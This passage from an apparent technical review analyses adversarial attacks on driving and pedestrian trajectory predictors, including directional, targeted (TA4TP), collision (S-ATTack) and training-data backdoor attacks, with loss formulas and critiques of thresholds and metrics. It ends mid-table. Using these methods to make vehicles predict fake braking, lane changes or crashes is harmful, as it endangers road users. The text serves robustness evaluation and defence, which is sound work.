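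GRIP++ on NGSIM has the highest rear score in the table, 5.85 m, but 5.30 m of that was already present on clean data, so the attack added only 0.55 m. The front attack moved the forecasts almost three times as far, by 1.54 m, but still scored −3.76 m because the average forecast remained well behind the true position. A reader who saw only the attacked scores would wrongly conclude that this model is the most vulnerable to fake braking and immune to fake acceleration.

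Subtracting the clean deviation removes the bias, and so does averaging the scores for two opposite directions, because their biases have opposite signs and cancel. Reporting the increase as a percentage doesn't help, because the clean deviation can be close to zero. The left deviation of Trajectron++ on Apolloscape grew about 600-fold, from 0.007 m to 4.14 m, mainly because its clean errors to the left and right nearly cancelled, even though its clean ADE was 1.31 m.

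Averaging opposite directions also shows the effect of a map in more detail. For Trajectron++ on nuScenes, the attack moved forecasts 2.39 m sideways without the map and 2.18 m with it. Lengthwise, it moved them 3.63 m without the map and 4.14 m with it. One plausible reason is that a lane map constrains where a car will go but contains little information about its speed. The gaps are small and come from 100 scenes, so they are suggestive at most.

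### Three case studies

An average error in metres doesn't show how the ego vehicle would respond, so Zhang and colleagues examined individual scenes. Three of these scenes involve a directional attack on GRIP++ with Apolloscape data. In each, the perturbation had to work for three seconds of repeated predictions, which is harder than the single-prediction attacks in the table.

In the first scene, the attacking vehicle drives straight ahead alongside the ego vehicle. A left attack that moved its past positions by at most 0.5 m raised the left deviation from 0.18 m to 1.27 m. The forecast then crossed the ego vehicle's path, as if the attacking vehicle were changing lanes. Following the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the ego vehicle would try to stop before the crossing point and need to brake at 12 m/s². This is more than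 the system permits in normal driving and probably more than the car could achieve. *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual maximum for an ordinary car as about 6 m/s².

Zhang and colleagues repeated this attack on a version of GRIP++ that they had trained to resist such perturbations. The forecast still crossed the ego vehicle's path, but the left deviation fell by 28% to 0.91 m and the required braking halved to 6 m/s², so the braking was far from proportional to the error.

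In the second scene, the attack instead hides a real lane change. The attacking vehicle was moving left into the ego vehicle's lane, and the clean forecast predicted this. A right attack with a limit of 1 m raised the right deviation from 0.61 m to 1.22 m, the smallest increase of the three, and the forecast went straight ahead. The attack delayed the point at which the predicted path first crossed the ego vehicle's path from time step 2 to time step 7, which left the ego vehicle 2.5 seconds less to react. Smoothing the observed track didn't help because the perturbed motion was already smooth.

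In the third, a longitudinal attack, the attacking vehicle drives about 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle at an almost constant speed. A rear attack, again with a limit of 1 m, made the attacking vehicle's speed fluctuate and raised the rear deviation from 0.22 m to 2.99 m. At one time step, the predicted path was half as long as before, and the planning logic slowed the ego vehicle to avoid the car in front. Smoothing worked well here because it removed much of the fluctuation.

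The three scenes show that directional errors can change a driving decision, but not how often they do. Zhang and colleagues chose the scenes as illustrations, and all three use the same predictor and dataset.

### Half a lane width

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their case studies that an average deviation of more than half a lane width, about 1.85 m in their datasets, is likely to have real consequences. They reason that the last predicted position would then probably be in a different lane. By this standard, 62.2% of their attacks were likely to have such consequences.

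This threshold is reasonable for lateral deviations, but it misses some obvious failures. Prediction A has an average left deviation of 1.83 m, which is 2 cm below the threshold, but it ends 3.7 m to the left, in the middle of the next lane. The average is low because the forecast starts close to the truth and drifts away, as most forecasts do. If a lateral deviation grows by the same amount at each of the six steps of an Apolloscape horizon, the last deviation is about 1.7 times the average. An average of 1.08 m would then put the centre of the car on the lane boundary at the last step, and the 1.27 m in the first case study would put it about 2.2 m to the left.

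Because of the car's width, its side reaches the line after a sideways movement of only 1 m, even from the middle of the lane. On local roads in the United States, as little as 0.3 m can be enough to enter the adjacent lane, according to *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The two lateral case studies, at 1.27 m and 1.22 m, are also well below the threshold, so applying it would have excluded the examples that show why lateral deviation matters.

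Half a lane width is not a meaningful threshold for longitudinal deviation. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers that distance, 1.85 m, in less than a fifth of a second. Prediction B is 4.0 m to the rear on average, more than twice the threshold, yet the ego vehicle can still drive past in the next lane. In the third case study, an error of about 3 m mattered because the two cars were only 10 m apart. If they had been 100 m apart, the planner would probably not have reacted.

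The 62.2% figure combines both directions, and Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate share for lateral attacks. In the table, 17 of the 20 longitudinal averages exceed 1.85 m, compared with 12 of the 20 lateral ones. This suggests that longitudinal deviations make up more than half of the 62.2%, although averages over scenes don't determine the share of individual attacks. Bias that is present without an attack may also contribute, since GRIP++ on NGSIM averaged 5.30 m to the rear without one, nearly three times the threshold.

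Prediction benchmarks offer a better model. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, uses separate lateral and longitudinal thresholds to decide whether a forecast is a miss, and scales them with speed to avoid penalising faster road users too heavily. *ModeSeq* (2024), which proposes a predictor, states that the longitudinal threshold is twice the lateral one and that the scaling factor rises from 0.5 at speeds below 1.4 m/s to 1 at 11 m/s. For a car at 10 m/s, the factor is about 0.95. In training, *ModeSeq* counts a forecast as a match only if it stays within both thresholds at every future time step, so W's errors could not cancel out.

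Scaling by the attacking vehicle's speed still leaves out the distance to the ego vehicle. Jiao and colleagues describe longitudinal behaviour, for a different purpose, by time headway, the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point. Time headway could also measure longitudinal attacks. At 10 m/s, a rear error of 3 m reduces a one-second headway to 0.7 seconds, but a five-second headway only to 4.7 seconds.

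### DTP-Attack

For Zhang and colleagues, the threshold was a way of reading results after the attack. In DTP-Attack, Li and colleagues make it part of the search. They take the same signed deviation and turn it into a yes-or-no criterion,

$$c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_r > \theta_r,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\theta_r$ = 2 m for left and right and 3 m for front and rear. As in their attacks on ADE and FDE, the search then looks for the smallest perturbation for which $c = 1$. Under attack, the average lateral deviations were between 2.01 m and 2.33 m and the longitudinal ones between 3.01 m and 3.21 m. Li and colleagues present this closeness to the threshold as evidence that an attacker can control the result, but it is largely what a search for the smallest perturbation should produce.

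An attack succeeds if it meets the criterion and the perturbed history passes a physical check. The success rates were 81% for GRIP++ on nuScenes and 76% on Apolloscape, 78% and 80% for Trajectron++ on the same two datasets, and 41% for Trajectron++ with a map. With 100 scenes per dataset, the first four rates are too close together to rank the models, but the drop to 41% is too large to be due to chance.

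Li and colleagues give one rate for each combination, without separating the four directions. They call it a rate for "lane deviation", so it may cover only the lateral attacks. It is also unclear how many attacks failed because they missed the deviation threshold and how many because they failed the physical check. The average deviations all exceed their thresholds, even for the model with a map, where most attacks failed. Either these averages leave out the attacks that missed the threshold, or nearly all attacks reached it and the failures were mostly histories that no car could drive. In the second case, the success rate would depend as much on the drivability of the perturbations as on the predictor.

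The physical check uses a vehicle model from SA-Attack. Yin and colleagues designed the model to generate smooth paths, and they limited how quickly the curvature can change to represent the limits of steering. This kind of check should detect impossible turns but may be less useful for detecting impossible braking.

Li and colleagues quote a limit of 0.45 m for these perturbations, but the sizes they list, from 0.12 m to 0.45 m, are for their attacks on ADE and FDE, and they list none for the directional attacks. They also call the measure a mean squared error but report it in metres. If the numbers are squared distances, the largest corresponds to a typical displacement of 0.67 m.

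A success rate depends heavily on the threshold. All three case studies would count as failures under these criteria, the lateral ones at 1.27 m and 1.22 m and the faked braking at 2.99 m, one centimetre short. With thresholds of 1.2 m and 2.9 m, the same three forecasts would count as successes. Prediction A also fails at 1.83 m, and B succeeds at 4.0 m. Li and colleagues varied the directional threshold from 2 m to 6 m and found that lower thresholds led to smaller final perturbations. They tracked perturbation size, not success rate, but a higher threshold would presumably reduce the rate because larger perturbations are less likely to pass the physical check.

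A threshold can also magnify small differences between models. In the white-box results of Zhang and colleagues, the map reduced the average lateral shift of Trajectron++ on nuScenes only from 2.39 m to 2.18 m. Both values are close to the 2 m threshold, where a small change can move many scenes across it. This may partly explain why DTP-Attack's success rate fell from 78% to 41%, although the two attacks differ in other ways.

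A predictor's bias on clean inputs makes the same threshold easier to reach in one direction than in the other. Without a map, Trajectron++ on nuScenes had a clean rear deviation of 1.31 m in these experiments. To reach 3 m, a rear attack therefore had to add 1.69 m on average, and a front attack 4.31 m. A criterion based on the change from the clean forecast would treat both directions alike.

### Estimating the direction of travel

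All of these scores depend on the arrow $r(t)$, which comes from two successive recorded positions. This works well at normal speeds but is less reliable at very low ones. A car at 10 m/s moves 5 m between two samples of Apolloscape, so a measurement error of 5 cm to one side turns the arrow by about half a degree. A car creeping at 0.5 m/s in a dataset with ten samples per second moves only 5 cm between samples, so the same error turns the arrow by 45 degrees. A forecast that is 4 m too far forward is then scored as 2.8 m to the front and 2.8 m to one side.

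If the car stands still, the two positions coincide and give no direction. This affects some of the scenes with the worst forecasts, such as a car stopping at a stop sign while the model predicts a steady speed. The forecast error keeps growing after the car has stopped, but the formula is undefined for those steps. An implementation has to skip them, reuse the last direction or use whatever direction results from measurement noise, and each choice gives a different score.

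Reversing causes another problem because the arrow flips and front becomes rear. Schumann and colleagues handled this when reconstructing a car's steering and acceleration from its recorded positions. If the direction of movement differs from the previous heading by more than 90 degrees, they keep the heading and make the speed negative. Otherwise, a car that backs up a few centimetres would seem to have made an impossibly sharp turn. The same rule would make the signed deviation more stable, but it doesn't provide a direction for a car that has been stationary from the start.

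On curves, the formula can even make one manoeuvre look like another. For example, a car may turn left through 90 degrees on a circle with a radius of 15 m while the model predicts that it will continue straight at the same speed. At the end of the turn, the car is 15 m forward and 15 m left of its starting point and faces left. The forecast puts it 23.6 m forward of the starting point. Relative to the car's new direction, this is 8.6 m too far right and 15 m too far back. Averaged over the whole turn, the deviation is 4.1 m to the right and 4.1 m to the rear.

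The predicted car never slows down, but its rear deviation is slightly higher than that of prediction B, in which the car brakes. A rear attack on a turning car can therefore score well by making the predictor miss the turn. A test of whether an attack can fake braking should also measure the predicted speed, or include only cars that drive straight ahead.

### Testing one direction at a time

An attack in one direction can miss a weakness in another. For GRIP++ on NGSIM, the left attack moved the forecasts by 1.28 m, but the right attack moved them by only 0.14 m. A tester who tried only the right attack would have considered this model almost immune to lateral attacks. The relevant side also depends on the scene. In the invented example, the ego vehicle is in the lane to the left, so a false lane change to the right would be harmless.

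Jiao and colleagues tested only right and front attacks. Their main predictor was LaneGCN, a graph network that uses a lane map. They ran it on Argoverse, a dataset of recorded city driving, to predict three seconds ahead. The attacks raised LaneGCN's right deviation from −0.01 m to 1.58 m and its front deviation from −0.25 m to 3.33 m. These results extend the findings of Zhang and colleagues to another model and dataset, with a similar gap between lateral and longitudinal errors.

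Jiao and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples, using attacks in one direction at a time. Training on front attacks reduced both lateral and longitudinal error, while training on right attacks mainly reduced lateral error. The right deviation under attack fell from 1.58 m to 0.59 m after training on right attacks and to 0.60 m after training on front attacks. The front deviation in this comparison fell from 3.59 m to 1.64 m after training on front attacks, but only to 3.01 m after training on right attacks. Jiao and colleagues did not test the opposite directions, so it is unknown whether a model trained on right attacks also resists left attacks.

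## Targeted attacks: making the model predict a chosen trajectory

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a complete future trajectory and searches for a perturbation that makes the model predict it. The attacker therefore specifies the predicted car's path and speed, whereas a left attack only pushes the forecast to the left. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, introduced TA4TP, which they believe was the first targeted attack on trajectory predictors.

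### Distance to the target

Let $z(t)$ be the position that the attacker wants the model to predict at time step $t$. For a single predicted trajectory, TA4TP minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\lVert \hat{y}(t) - z(t) \rVert, \qquad w_t \in [0,1], \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = 1.$$

The weight $w_t$ sets how much a miss at step $t$ counts. The ground truth doesn't appear in the formula at all.

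In the invented scene, suppose the attacker wants the ego vehicle to predict that the car will be in the ego vehicle's lane after three seconds. The target trajectory is (10, 0), (20, 1.3), (30, 3.7), and its points have weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, respectively. We assume that the unattacked forecast equals the true trajectory.

| Forecast | Miss at 1 s (m) | Miss at 2 s (m) | Miss at 3 s (m) | Weighted distance to target (m) | ADE (m) |
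|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.28 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.83 |
| B | 2.0 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 5.26 | 4.0 |

Prediction A almost matches the target. Prediction B has the largest displacement error of the three, but it is further from the target than the prediction made without an attack.

The weights matter when an attack moves the forecast only part of the way to the target. A forecast that misses the target by 1.5 m at only the first step has the same unweighted average miss, 0.5 m, as one that misses by 1.5 m at only the last step. With the weights above, the first scores 0.25 m and the second 0.75 m. Tan and colleagues also increase the weights over the horizon, because an attacker may care much more about where the forecast ends than about its route. Distances from papers that use different weights therefore aren't directly comparable.

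The gradient has the same form as for ADE, with the target in place of the truth:

$$\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, J_t^{\top}\, \frac{\hat{y}(t)-z(t)}{\lVert \hat{y}(t)-z(t)\rVert}.$$

Stepping against the gradient pulls each predicted point straight towards its target point, whichever side of the true trajectory the clean forecast is on. But the pull doesn't weaken as a point approaches its target, so a search with a fixed step size tends to overshoot. TA4TP allows the step size to change from round to round.

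### The search

TA4TP is a white-box attack that uses PGD from a random start. It stops when the weighted distance falls below a tolerance, 0.02 m in the main experiments, or after 100 rounds. If the perturbed history breaks a limit, TA4TP shrinks the displacement of each past position by its own factor between 0 and 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues shrink the whole perturbation by a single factor. Each factor is as large as the limits permit, so one position over the limit need not weaken the perturbation at the others. But the search can't set the factors independently, because the limits cover speed and acceleration, and shrinking one displacement and not the next changes the apparent speed between the two positions. Tan and colleagues explain only that they use a line search. They acknowledge that shrinking towards the original position may miss a closer permitted point when the permitted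 set has an irregular shape.

### Results on GRIP++ and Trajectron++

Tan and colleagues drew 100 scenes each from Apolloscape and nuScenes and used Zhang and colleagues' limits, including a maximum displacement of 1 m per past position. They left out the nuScenes maps and scored only Trajectron++'s most likely trajectory. They optimised the attack with Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate. In a separate test that serves as a baseline, they replaced the attack with small random noise on the recorded history.

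| Predictor | Dataset | Clean ADE (m) | Truth to target (m) | Attacked forecast to target (m) | Forecast to target with random noise (m) | Time per attack (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 0.013 | 2.363 | 0.140 | 2.260 | 19 |
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 0.246 | 1.527 | 0.111 | 1.219 | 13 |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 0.152 | 2.698 | 0.284 | 2.153 | 162 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.450 | 0.937 | 0.031 | 1.040 | 145 |

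After the attack, the forecast was 0.03 m to 0.28 m from the target, or 3% to 11% of the distance between truth and target. The percentages are approximate because the distances to the target are weighted, while the distance from the truth is a plain average. Random noise left the forecasts 1 m or more from the target, so chance clearly does not explain the attack's results.

The clean errors that Tan and colleagues report are hard to believe. For the same models and datasets, Zhang and colleagues measured clean ADEs 9 to 150 times as large. For GRIP++ on Apolloscape, they measured 1.97 m, while Tan and colleagues report 0.013 m, which is probably less than the error in the recorded positions. The noise moved each position by at most 2% of the average spacing between positions, a limit of about 10 cm for a car at 10 m/s, yet it raised this ADE to 0.413 m. A model might behave like this on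 scenes it had seen in training, but Tan and colleagues describe the scenes as test cases and don't explain the low errors. It is unclear how far the results apply to models with ordinary clean errors until someone repeats the attack on them.

One of the noise results also conflicts with the others. With noise, Trajectron++ on nuScenes had an ADE of 3.71 m, and its targets were 0.94 m from the truth, so the unweighted average distance between forecasts and targets must have been at least 2.77 m. The reported weighted distance is only 1.04 m, but weighting should have raised the average, if anything, because the late steps carry the most weight and usually have the largest errors.

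Averages can also hide complete failures. If 90 attacks stopped at 0.02 m and the other ten didn't move the forecast at all, the average for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape would still be about 0.28 m. A smaller test suggests that the scenes vary a lot. On 20 random Apolloscape scenes, the attack on Trajectron++ ended an average of 0.034 m from the target, about an eighth of the distance on the full 100. To study traffic density, Tan and colleagues removed all but one of the other road users from those 20 scenes. The average distance rose from 0.034 m to 0.102 m for Trajectron++ and from 0.215 m to 0.331 m for GRIP++. They suggest that models may be easier to fool in dense traffic, but caution that this could be specific to their setup. A histogram of final distances, or the share of attacks that came within a stated tolerance of the target, would have been more informative than the mean.

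An attack that takes more than two minutes is far too slow to plan while driving. With only 10 rounds, GRIP++ attacks took about 4 to 5 seconds and Trajectron++ attacks 36 to 39 seconds, and the forecasts ended 0.08 m to 0.36 m from their targets. Tan and colleagues describe this as at least a tenfold speedup, but with Adam it is three- to fivefold. They propose that an adversary could compute perturbations in advance and pick one from a library on the road. The stored perturbation would have to work in traffic different from the traffic it was computed for.

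Imprecise driving seems to be less of an obstacle. Adding random noise to the perturbed histories moved the forecasts 0.06 m to 0.22 m further from their targets, leaving them 0.10 m to 0.51 m away. This was much less than the 0.4 m to 3.3 m that the same noise added to the errors on clean histories. Tan and colleagues suggest that this difference could help detect attacks, since a forecast that barely changes when noise is added would be suspicious.

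### How far away the targets were

The targets were on average 0.94 m to 2.70 m from the true trajectories, which is close compared with how far attacks can shift these models' predictions. Under similar limits, Zhang and colleagues' ADE attacks increased the error of the same four model-dataset combinations by 2.9 m to 5.8 m.

Whether a target at this distance would affect a planner depends on its direction, which Tan and colleagues don't report. An average of 0.94 m over a six-second nuScenes horizon could mean that the predicted car drives 0.3 m/s faster than the real one, which would hardly affect the ego vehicle. It could also mean a steady sideways drift that ends 1.7 m from the car's true position, close to the lane boundary. On Apolloscape, an average of 2.70 m would be enough for a complete lane change within three seconds.

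Larger manoeuvres remain mostly untested. If a car at 10 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², its positions over an Apolloscape horizon differ by 7.5 m on average from those of a car that keeps its speed. A target with this hard stop would be almost three times as far away as the average Apolloscape target in these experiments. The attack failed on the one demanding target that Tan and colleagues illustrate, a car moving much faster than its history suggests. They attribute this to the physical limits and write that reaching such a target would require relaxing them.

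### More expressive and more constrained

Tan and colleagues argue that targeted attacks are more expressive than untargeted ones because the attacker can choose the unsafe situation. In their driving example, car A tries to make car C predict that A will accelerate and move in between C and a third car. An attack that only maximises the error might send the forecast into a lane on the left or right, where it may endanger nobody. In their second example, a drone heading for a restricted area tries to make a pursuing drone predict a course away from the area. A large error in some other direction might still raise the alarm.

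This argument works well against ADE and FDE but is weaker against the lateral and longitudinal attacks that Zhang and colleagues had already published. Those attacks would be enough to fake a lane change if the details of the path don't matter.

Schumann and colleagues later wrote that targeted attacks often have a more constrained range of possible outcomes than other attacks. They don't elaborate, but the two claims are compatible because the earlier one concerns the choice of target and theirs concerns a single run. Any forecast that a permitted perturbation can produce could be chosen as the target, including the one with the largest possible ADE, so targeted attacks can produce every outcome that the other attacks can. Once the target is fixed, though, only forecasts close to it count as success, while any large error helps an ADE attack.

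*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports the same relationship for image classifiers. It describes an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. With ten classes, an attacker can try all nine wrong ones. But a trajectory target for Apolloscape has twelve coordinates, and allowing just five values for each would give 244 million targets, most of them impossible to drive.

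### When the attack misses

A forecast that ends far from its target may mean that the model withstood the attack. It may also mean that no permitted perturbation leads to the target, or that one exists but the search failed to find it.

Some predictors cannot produce certain targets because of how they work. The straight-line rule from the discussion of displacement error can predict only straight-line motion at constant speed. The target in the invented scene curves, so even the best straight line has an error of 0.18 m, no matter how far the attack moves the history. Trajectron++ converts its forecasts into drivable paths, which rules out a target with a sharp corner. These limits don't make a model safe, since many dangerous trajectories are smooth.

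A tester can check the search itself by planting targets that are known to be reachable. To plant one, the tester applies a random permitted perturbation and uses the model's resulting prediction as the target. A search that misses many planted targets is too weak to support conclusions about other targets. If it finds the planted targets but misses the dangerous ones, the tester can relax the perturbation limits step by step to see how much more freedom an attacker would need. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives similar advice for defences in general, saying that a failed attack with default settings is weak evidence of robustness and that testers should adapt their attacks to the model they are testing.

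To prove that a target is unreachable, one needs a bound on everything the model could predict. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, calculated such bounds for pedestrian predictors. They run the predictor on 100 copies of the history, each with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and take the median of every predicted coordinate. If $R$ is the total size of a perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates), the median must stay between two quantiles of the outputs for the unperturbed history:

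$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)} \;\le\; \text{median after perturbation} \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $R = \sigma$, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. A target outside the bounds is unreachable for the smoothed predictor, though possibly not for the original one.

Bahari and colleagues set $R$ to 0.1 m and obtained bounds that extended about 0.8 m to 1.1 m from the predicted final position. TA4TP is allowed to move each of six Apolloscape positions by 1 m, which gives a perturbation with a total size of 2.4 m. For a perturbation that large, the bounds would depend on outputs that occur about once in two billion samples, even with the strongest noise Bahari and colleagues used, 0.4 m. This method can therefore rule out targets only for much smaller perturbations.

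*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies that forecasts stay within a chosen distance of the truth. One version of the certificate covers only the predicted trajectory closest to the truth, which doesn't help here because another prediction could still match the target. The other version covers all the predictions. For Trajectron++ in one pedestrian scene, this version certified an ADE within 2 m under perturbations with a total size of up to 0.73 m. That would make targets that are on average more than 2 m from the truth mostly unreachable, but not entirely, because the certificate holds for at least half of the noisy copies of a history and, in practice, for 99% of the predictions from each copy. For AgentFormer, the method could not certify a 2 m limit.

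### Who picks the targets

The choice of target can reverse a result. If the attacker in the invented scene wanted to fake braking and used prediction B as the target, B would score 0 and A 5.27 m. In the experiments, the targets for GRIP++ on nuScenes were 1.53 m from the truth and those for Trajectron++ were 0.94 m from it. Trajectron++'s predictions ended up closer to their targets, but they also had a shorter distance to move, so this doesn't show that the model is easier to manipulate. Tan and colleagues give no rule for selecting the targets.

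A fair comparison would test every model on the same list of manoeuvres, fixed in advance, for example braking and lane changes of several strengths. Results could be reported for a random manoeuvre, the easiest and the hardest, as Carlini and Wagner do for the wrong classes of a classifier. The result for the easiest manoeuvre shows what an opportunistic attacker could achieve. If the attack succeeds even for the hardest manoeuvre, the attacker can produce any forecast on the list.

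Even then, each success shows only that the model can produce one particular forecast. The list of targets may omit a more dangerous forecast, and an attack that reached its target with a 1 m perturbation limit might have needed only 0.2 m. The second problem, though not the first, could be addressed by reporting the smallest perturbation that brings the forecast within a fixed tolerance of the target.

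A short list is enough if the tester cares about a short list of failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition (2024)* uses the term "targeted robustness" for resistance to specific wrong answers rather than to all of them. A developer worried about false cut-ins could likewise test only those. (Some attacks take their target from the scene itself: the ego vehicle's path, to fake a collision, or the model's own clean forecast, to hide one.)

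### Other ways to choose the outcome

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can train the model to predict the target, instead of searching for a perturbation that produces it. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) altered between 5% and 30% of the training scenes so that the AutoBot predictor learned to associate a trigger, such as a nearby car braking, with a chosen forecast for another car, either braking or a right turn. They note that the target doesn't have to be strictly drivable, though an absurd one would be easy to detect.

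The planted forecasts were much less precise than those of TA4TP. When the trigger was a car 25 m ahead, AutoBot's forecasts differed from the planted braking by 5.6 m on average with 10% of the scenes altered and by 3.4 m with 30%. The model's ordinary error on nuScenes is 3.5 m, so with 30% of the scenes altered it had learned the false behaviour about as well as it normally predicts real driving.

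DTP-Attack requires only a direction and a minimum deviation, not a full trajectory. Li and colleagues begin the search by sampling random perturbations until one meets this criterion, and one that shifts the forecast 2 m to the left is far easier to find than one that makes the model match a target at every step. In their illustrated example, an attack on Trajectron++ with Apolloscape data, the first perturbation was 9.48 m, and the search took 2,007 runs of the model to shrink it to 0.29 m.

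The JackZebra attack has a target well beyond the prediction horizon. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI (2026)*, it uses visual patterns on the attacker's vehicle to steer an autonomous vehicle to a destination the attacker chooses. It targets the route the autonomous vehicle itself drives, whereas TA4TP controls a few seconds of the forecast for another car.

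## Collision attacks: making the model predict a crash that will not happen

A collision attack searches for a perturbation that makes the model predict a crash. Researchers use this name for two objectives. In the first, the forecasts for two road users have to meet, and the search can change both because the model predicts both. In the second, the forecast for the attacking vehicle has to meet the ego vehicle's recorded path, which stays fixed. Schumann and colleagues use the second in their 2025 experiments and trace it partly to S-ATTack, although S-ATTack, an attack on pedestrian predictors, uses the first.

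If the forecasts for two pedestrians collide, they are inconsistent with each other, even if the ego vehicle is nowhere near. The planner may brake if a forecast collides with the ego vehicle's own path.

### Choosing a collision point

Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, introduced S-ATTack to test whether pedestrian predictors have learned that people avoid each other. The attack changes one pedestrian's history and leaves the neighbours' histories alone. After each run of the model, it computes the predicted distance to every neighbour $j$ at every future time step $t$,

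$$d_{j,t} = \lVert \hat{y}_j(t) - \hat{y}_{\text{att}}(t) \rVert ,$$

and puts these distances in a matrix with one row per neighbour and one column per time step. Any entry below 0.2 m counts as a collision. The search uses PGD, may move each past position by at most 0.2 m, and stops at the first collision or after 100 rounds.

Saadatnejad and colleagues compare three losses based on this matrix. The no-attention loss shrinks all distances together:

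$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{none}} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j,t} d_{j,t}^2}.$$

Because the distances are squared, the largest ones have the strongest gradient, so the search pulls hardest towards the farthest neighbours, which are the least likely to collide. The paper nevertheless describes the objective as giving every neighbour the same attention.

The hard-attention loss uses only the smallest distance and adds a penalty on the size of the perturbation:

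$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \min_{j,t} d_{j,t} + \lambda_r \lVert \delta \rVert, \qquad \lambda_r = 0.1.$$

However, the smallest distance isn't always the easiest one to close. Suppose a pedestrian has neighbour P on the right and neighbour Q on the left, with these predicted distances:

| Neighbour | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 m | 2.1 m | 1.3 m |
| Q | 0.9 m | 1.6 m | 2.4 m |

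Assume that the predictor is the straight-line rule from the discussion of displacement error and the neighbours don't react. If the attack moves the last observed position by $x$ towards a neighbour and the position before it by $x$ in the opposite direction, the forecast shifts by $3x$ after one step, $5x$ after two and $7x$ after three. Hard attention selects Q at step 1. Reducing the distance to Q from 0.9 m to 0.2 m would require an $x$ of 0.23 m, which is over the limit. P is 1.3 m away at step 3, but a collision with it needs an $x$ of only 0.16 m.

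The soft-attention loss lets the search choose the collision point. Each entry of the matrix gets a weight $w_{j,t}$, and the search adjusts the weights and the perturbation together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t} \tanh(d_{j,t}) + \lambda_r \lVert \delta \rVert - \lambda_w \lVert w \rVert, \qquad w_{j,t} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t} = 1.$$

The hyperbolic tangent levels off at large distances, so with equal weights the gradient from an entry at 3 m is only about one fortieth of that from an entry at 1 m. The last term, with $\lambda_w = 0.5$, rewards uneven weights. All entries start with the same weight, and by the end one entry has nearly all the weight. Saadatnejad and colleagues call this version S-ATTack.

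### Six pedestrian predictors

Saadatnejad and colleagues attacked six predictors, treating each pedestrian in a scene as the attacker in turn. The first four predictors use TrajNet++, a benchmark that combines several pedestrian datasets. The collision rate is the share of cases in which the attacking pedestrian's forecast collides with at least one neighbour's.

| Predictor | How it models neighbours | Data | Collision rate, clean → attacked | Average perturbation |
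|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | Pools the internal states of nearby pedestrians | TrajNet++ | 7.8% → 89.8% | 0.031 m |
| Social-Attention | Learns how much each neighbour matters | TrajNet++ | 9.4% → 86.4% | 0.057 m |
| Social-GAN | Keeps the strongest signals from the neighbourhood | TrajNet++ | 13.9% → 85.0% | 0.034 m |
| D-Pool | Pools relative positions and velocities | TrajNet++ | 7.3% → 88.0% | 0.042 m |
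| Social-STGCNN | Links pedestrians in a graph | ETH and UCY | 16.3% → 59.1% | 0.11 m |
| PECNet | Learns how much each neighbour matters | Stanford Drone | 15.0% → 64.9% | 0.071 m |

The last two predictors have the lowest rates under attack, but they ran on different data, so they aren't necessarily more robust than the first four. All six models predicted collisions in 7% to 16% of cases before any attack. Real pedestrians collide much less often in recordings of this kind, as *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) notes.

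The 0.2 m limit is based on the accuracy of tracking software, since even the best methods misplace a person by more than 0.2 m per frame on average. Random noise averaging 0.199 m raised D-Pool's collision rate only from 7.3% to 17.6%, while S-ATTack reached 88.0% with about a fifth of that displacement. The attack result therefore doesn't show that ordinary tracking errors make these models predict collisions nearly 90% of the time. Real tracking errors are not independent random noise, though, and Saadatnejad and colleagues call for tests with realistic error distributions.

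The choice of loss had a large effect on D-Pool, and most of the benefit came from concentrating on a single point. The no-attention loss reached a collision rate of 44.7% with an average perturbation of 0.179 m, close to the limit. Hard attention reached 84.8% with 0.041 m. Soft attention added only 3.2 percentage points, with a similar average perturbation of 0.042 m. In one scene that Saadatnejad and colleagues illustrate, soft attention picked a more distant collision point and needed 0.014 m instead of 0.04 m, but such reductions evidently weren't typical.

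Saadatnejad and colleagues conclude that the models have some social understanding, though too little to prevent collisions. In another illustrated scene, they kept the neighbours' forecasts frozen while computing the perturbation. The attack steered the pedestrian towards a neighbour's frozen position, but when the full model ran, the neighbour's forecast moved out of the way and there was no collision. The normal attack succeeded in the same scene because it could account for this reaction.

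### Transfer, smoothing and retraining

Perturbations computed for one predictor often made another predict collisions. The rows below give the model for which Saadatnejad and colleagues computed the perturbations, and the columns give the model on which they tested them.

| Attacked model | Tested on Social-LSTM | Tested on Social-Attention | Tested on Social-GAN | Tested on D-Pool | Tested on Social Forces |
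|---|---|---|---|---|---|
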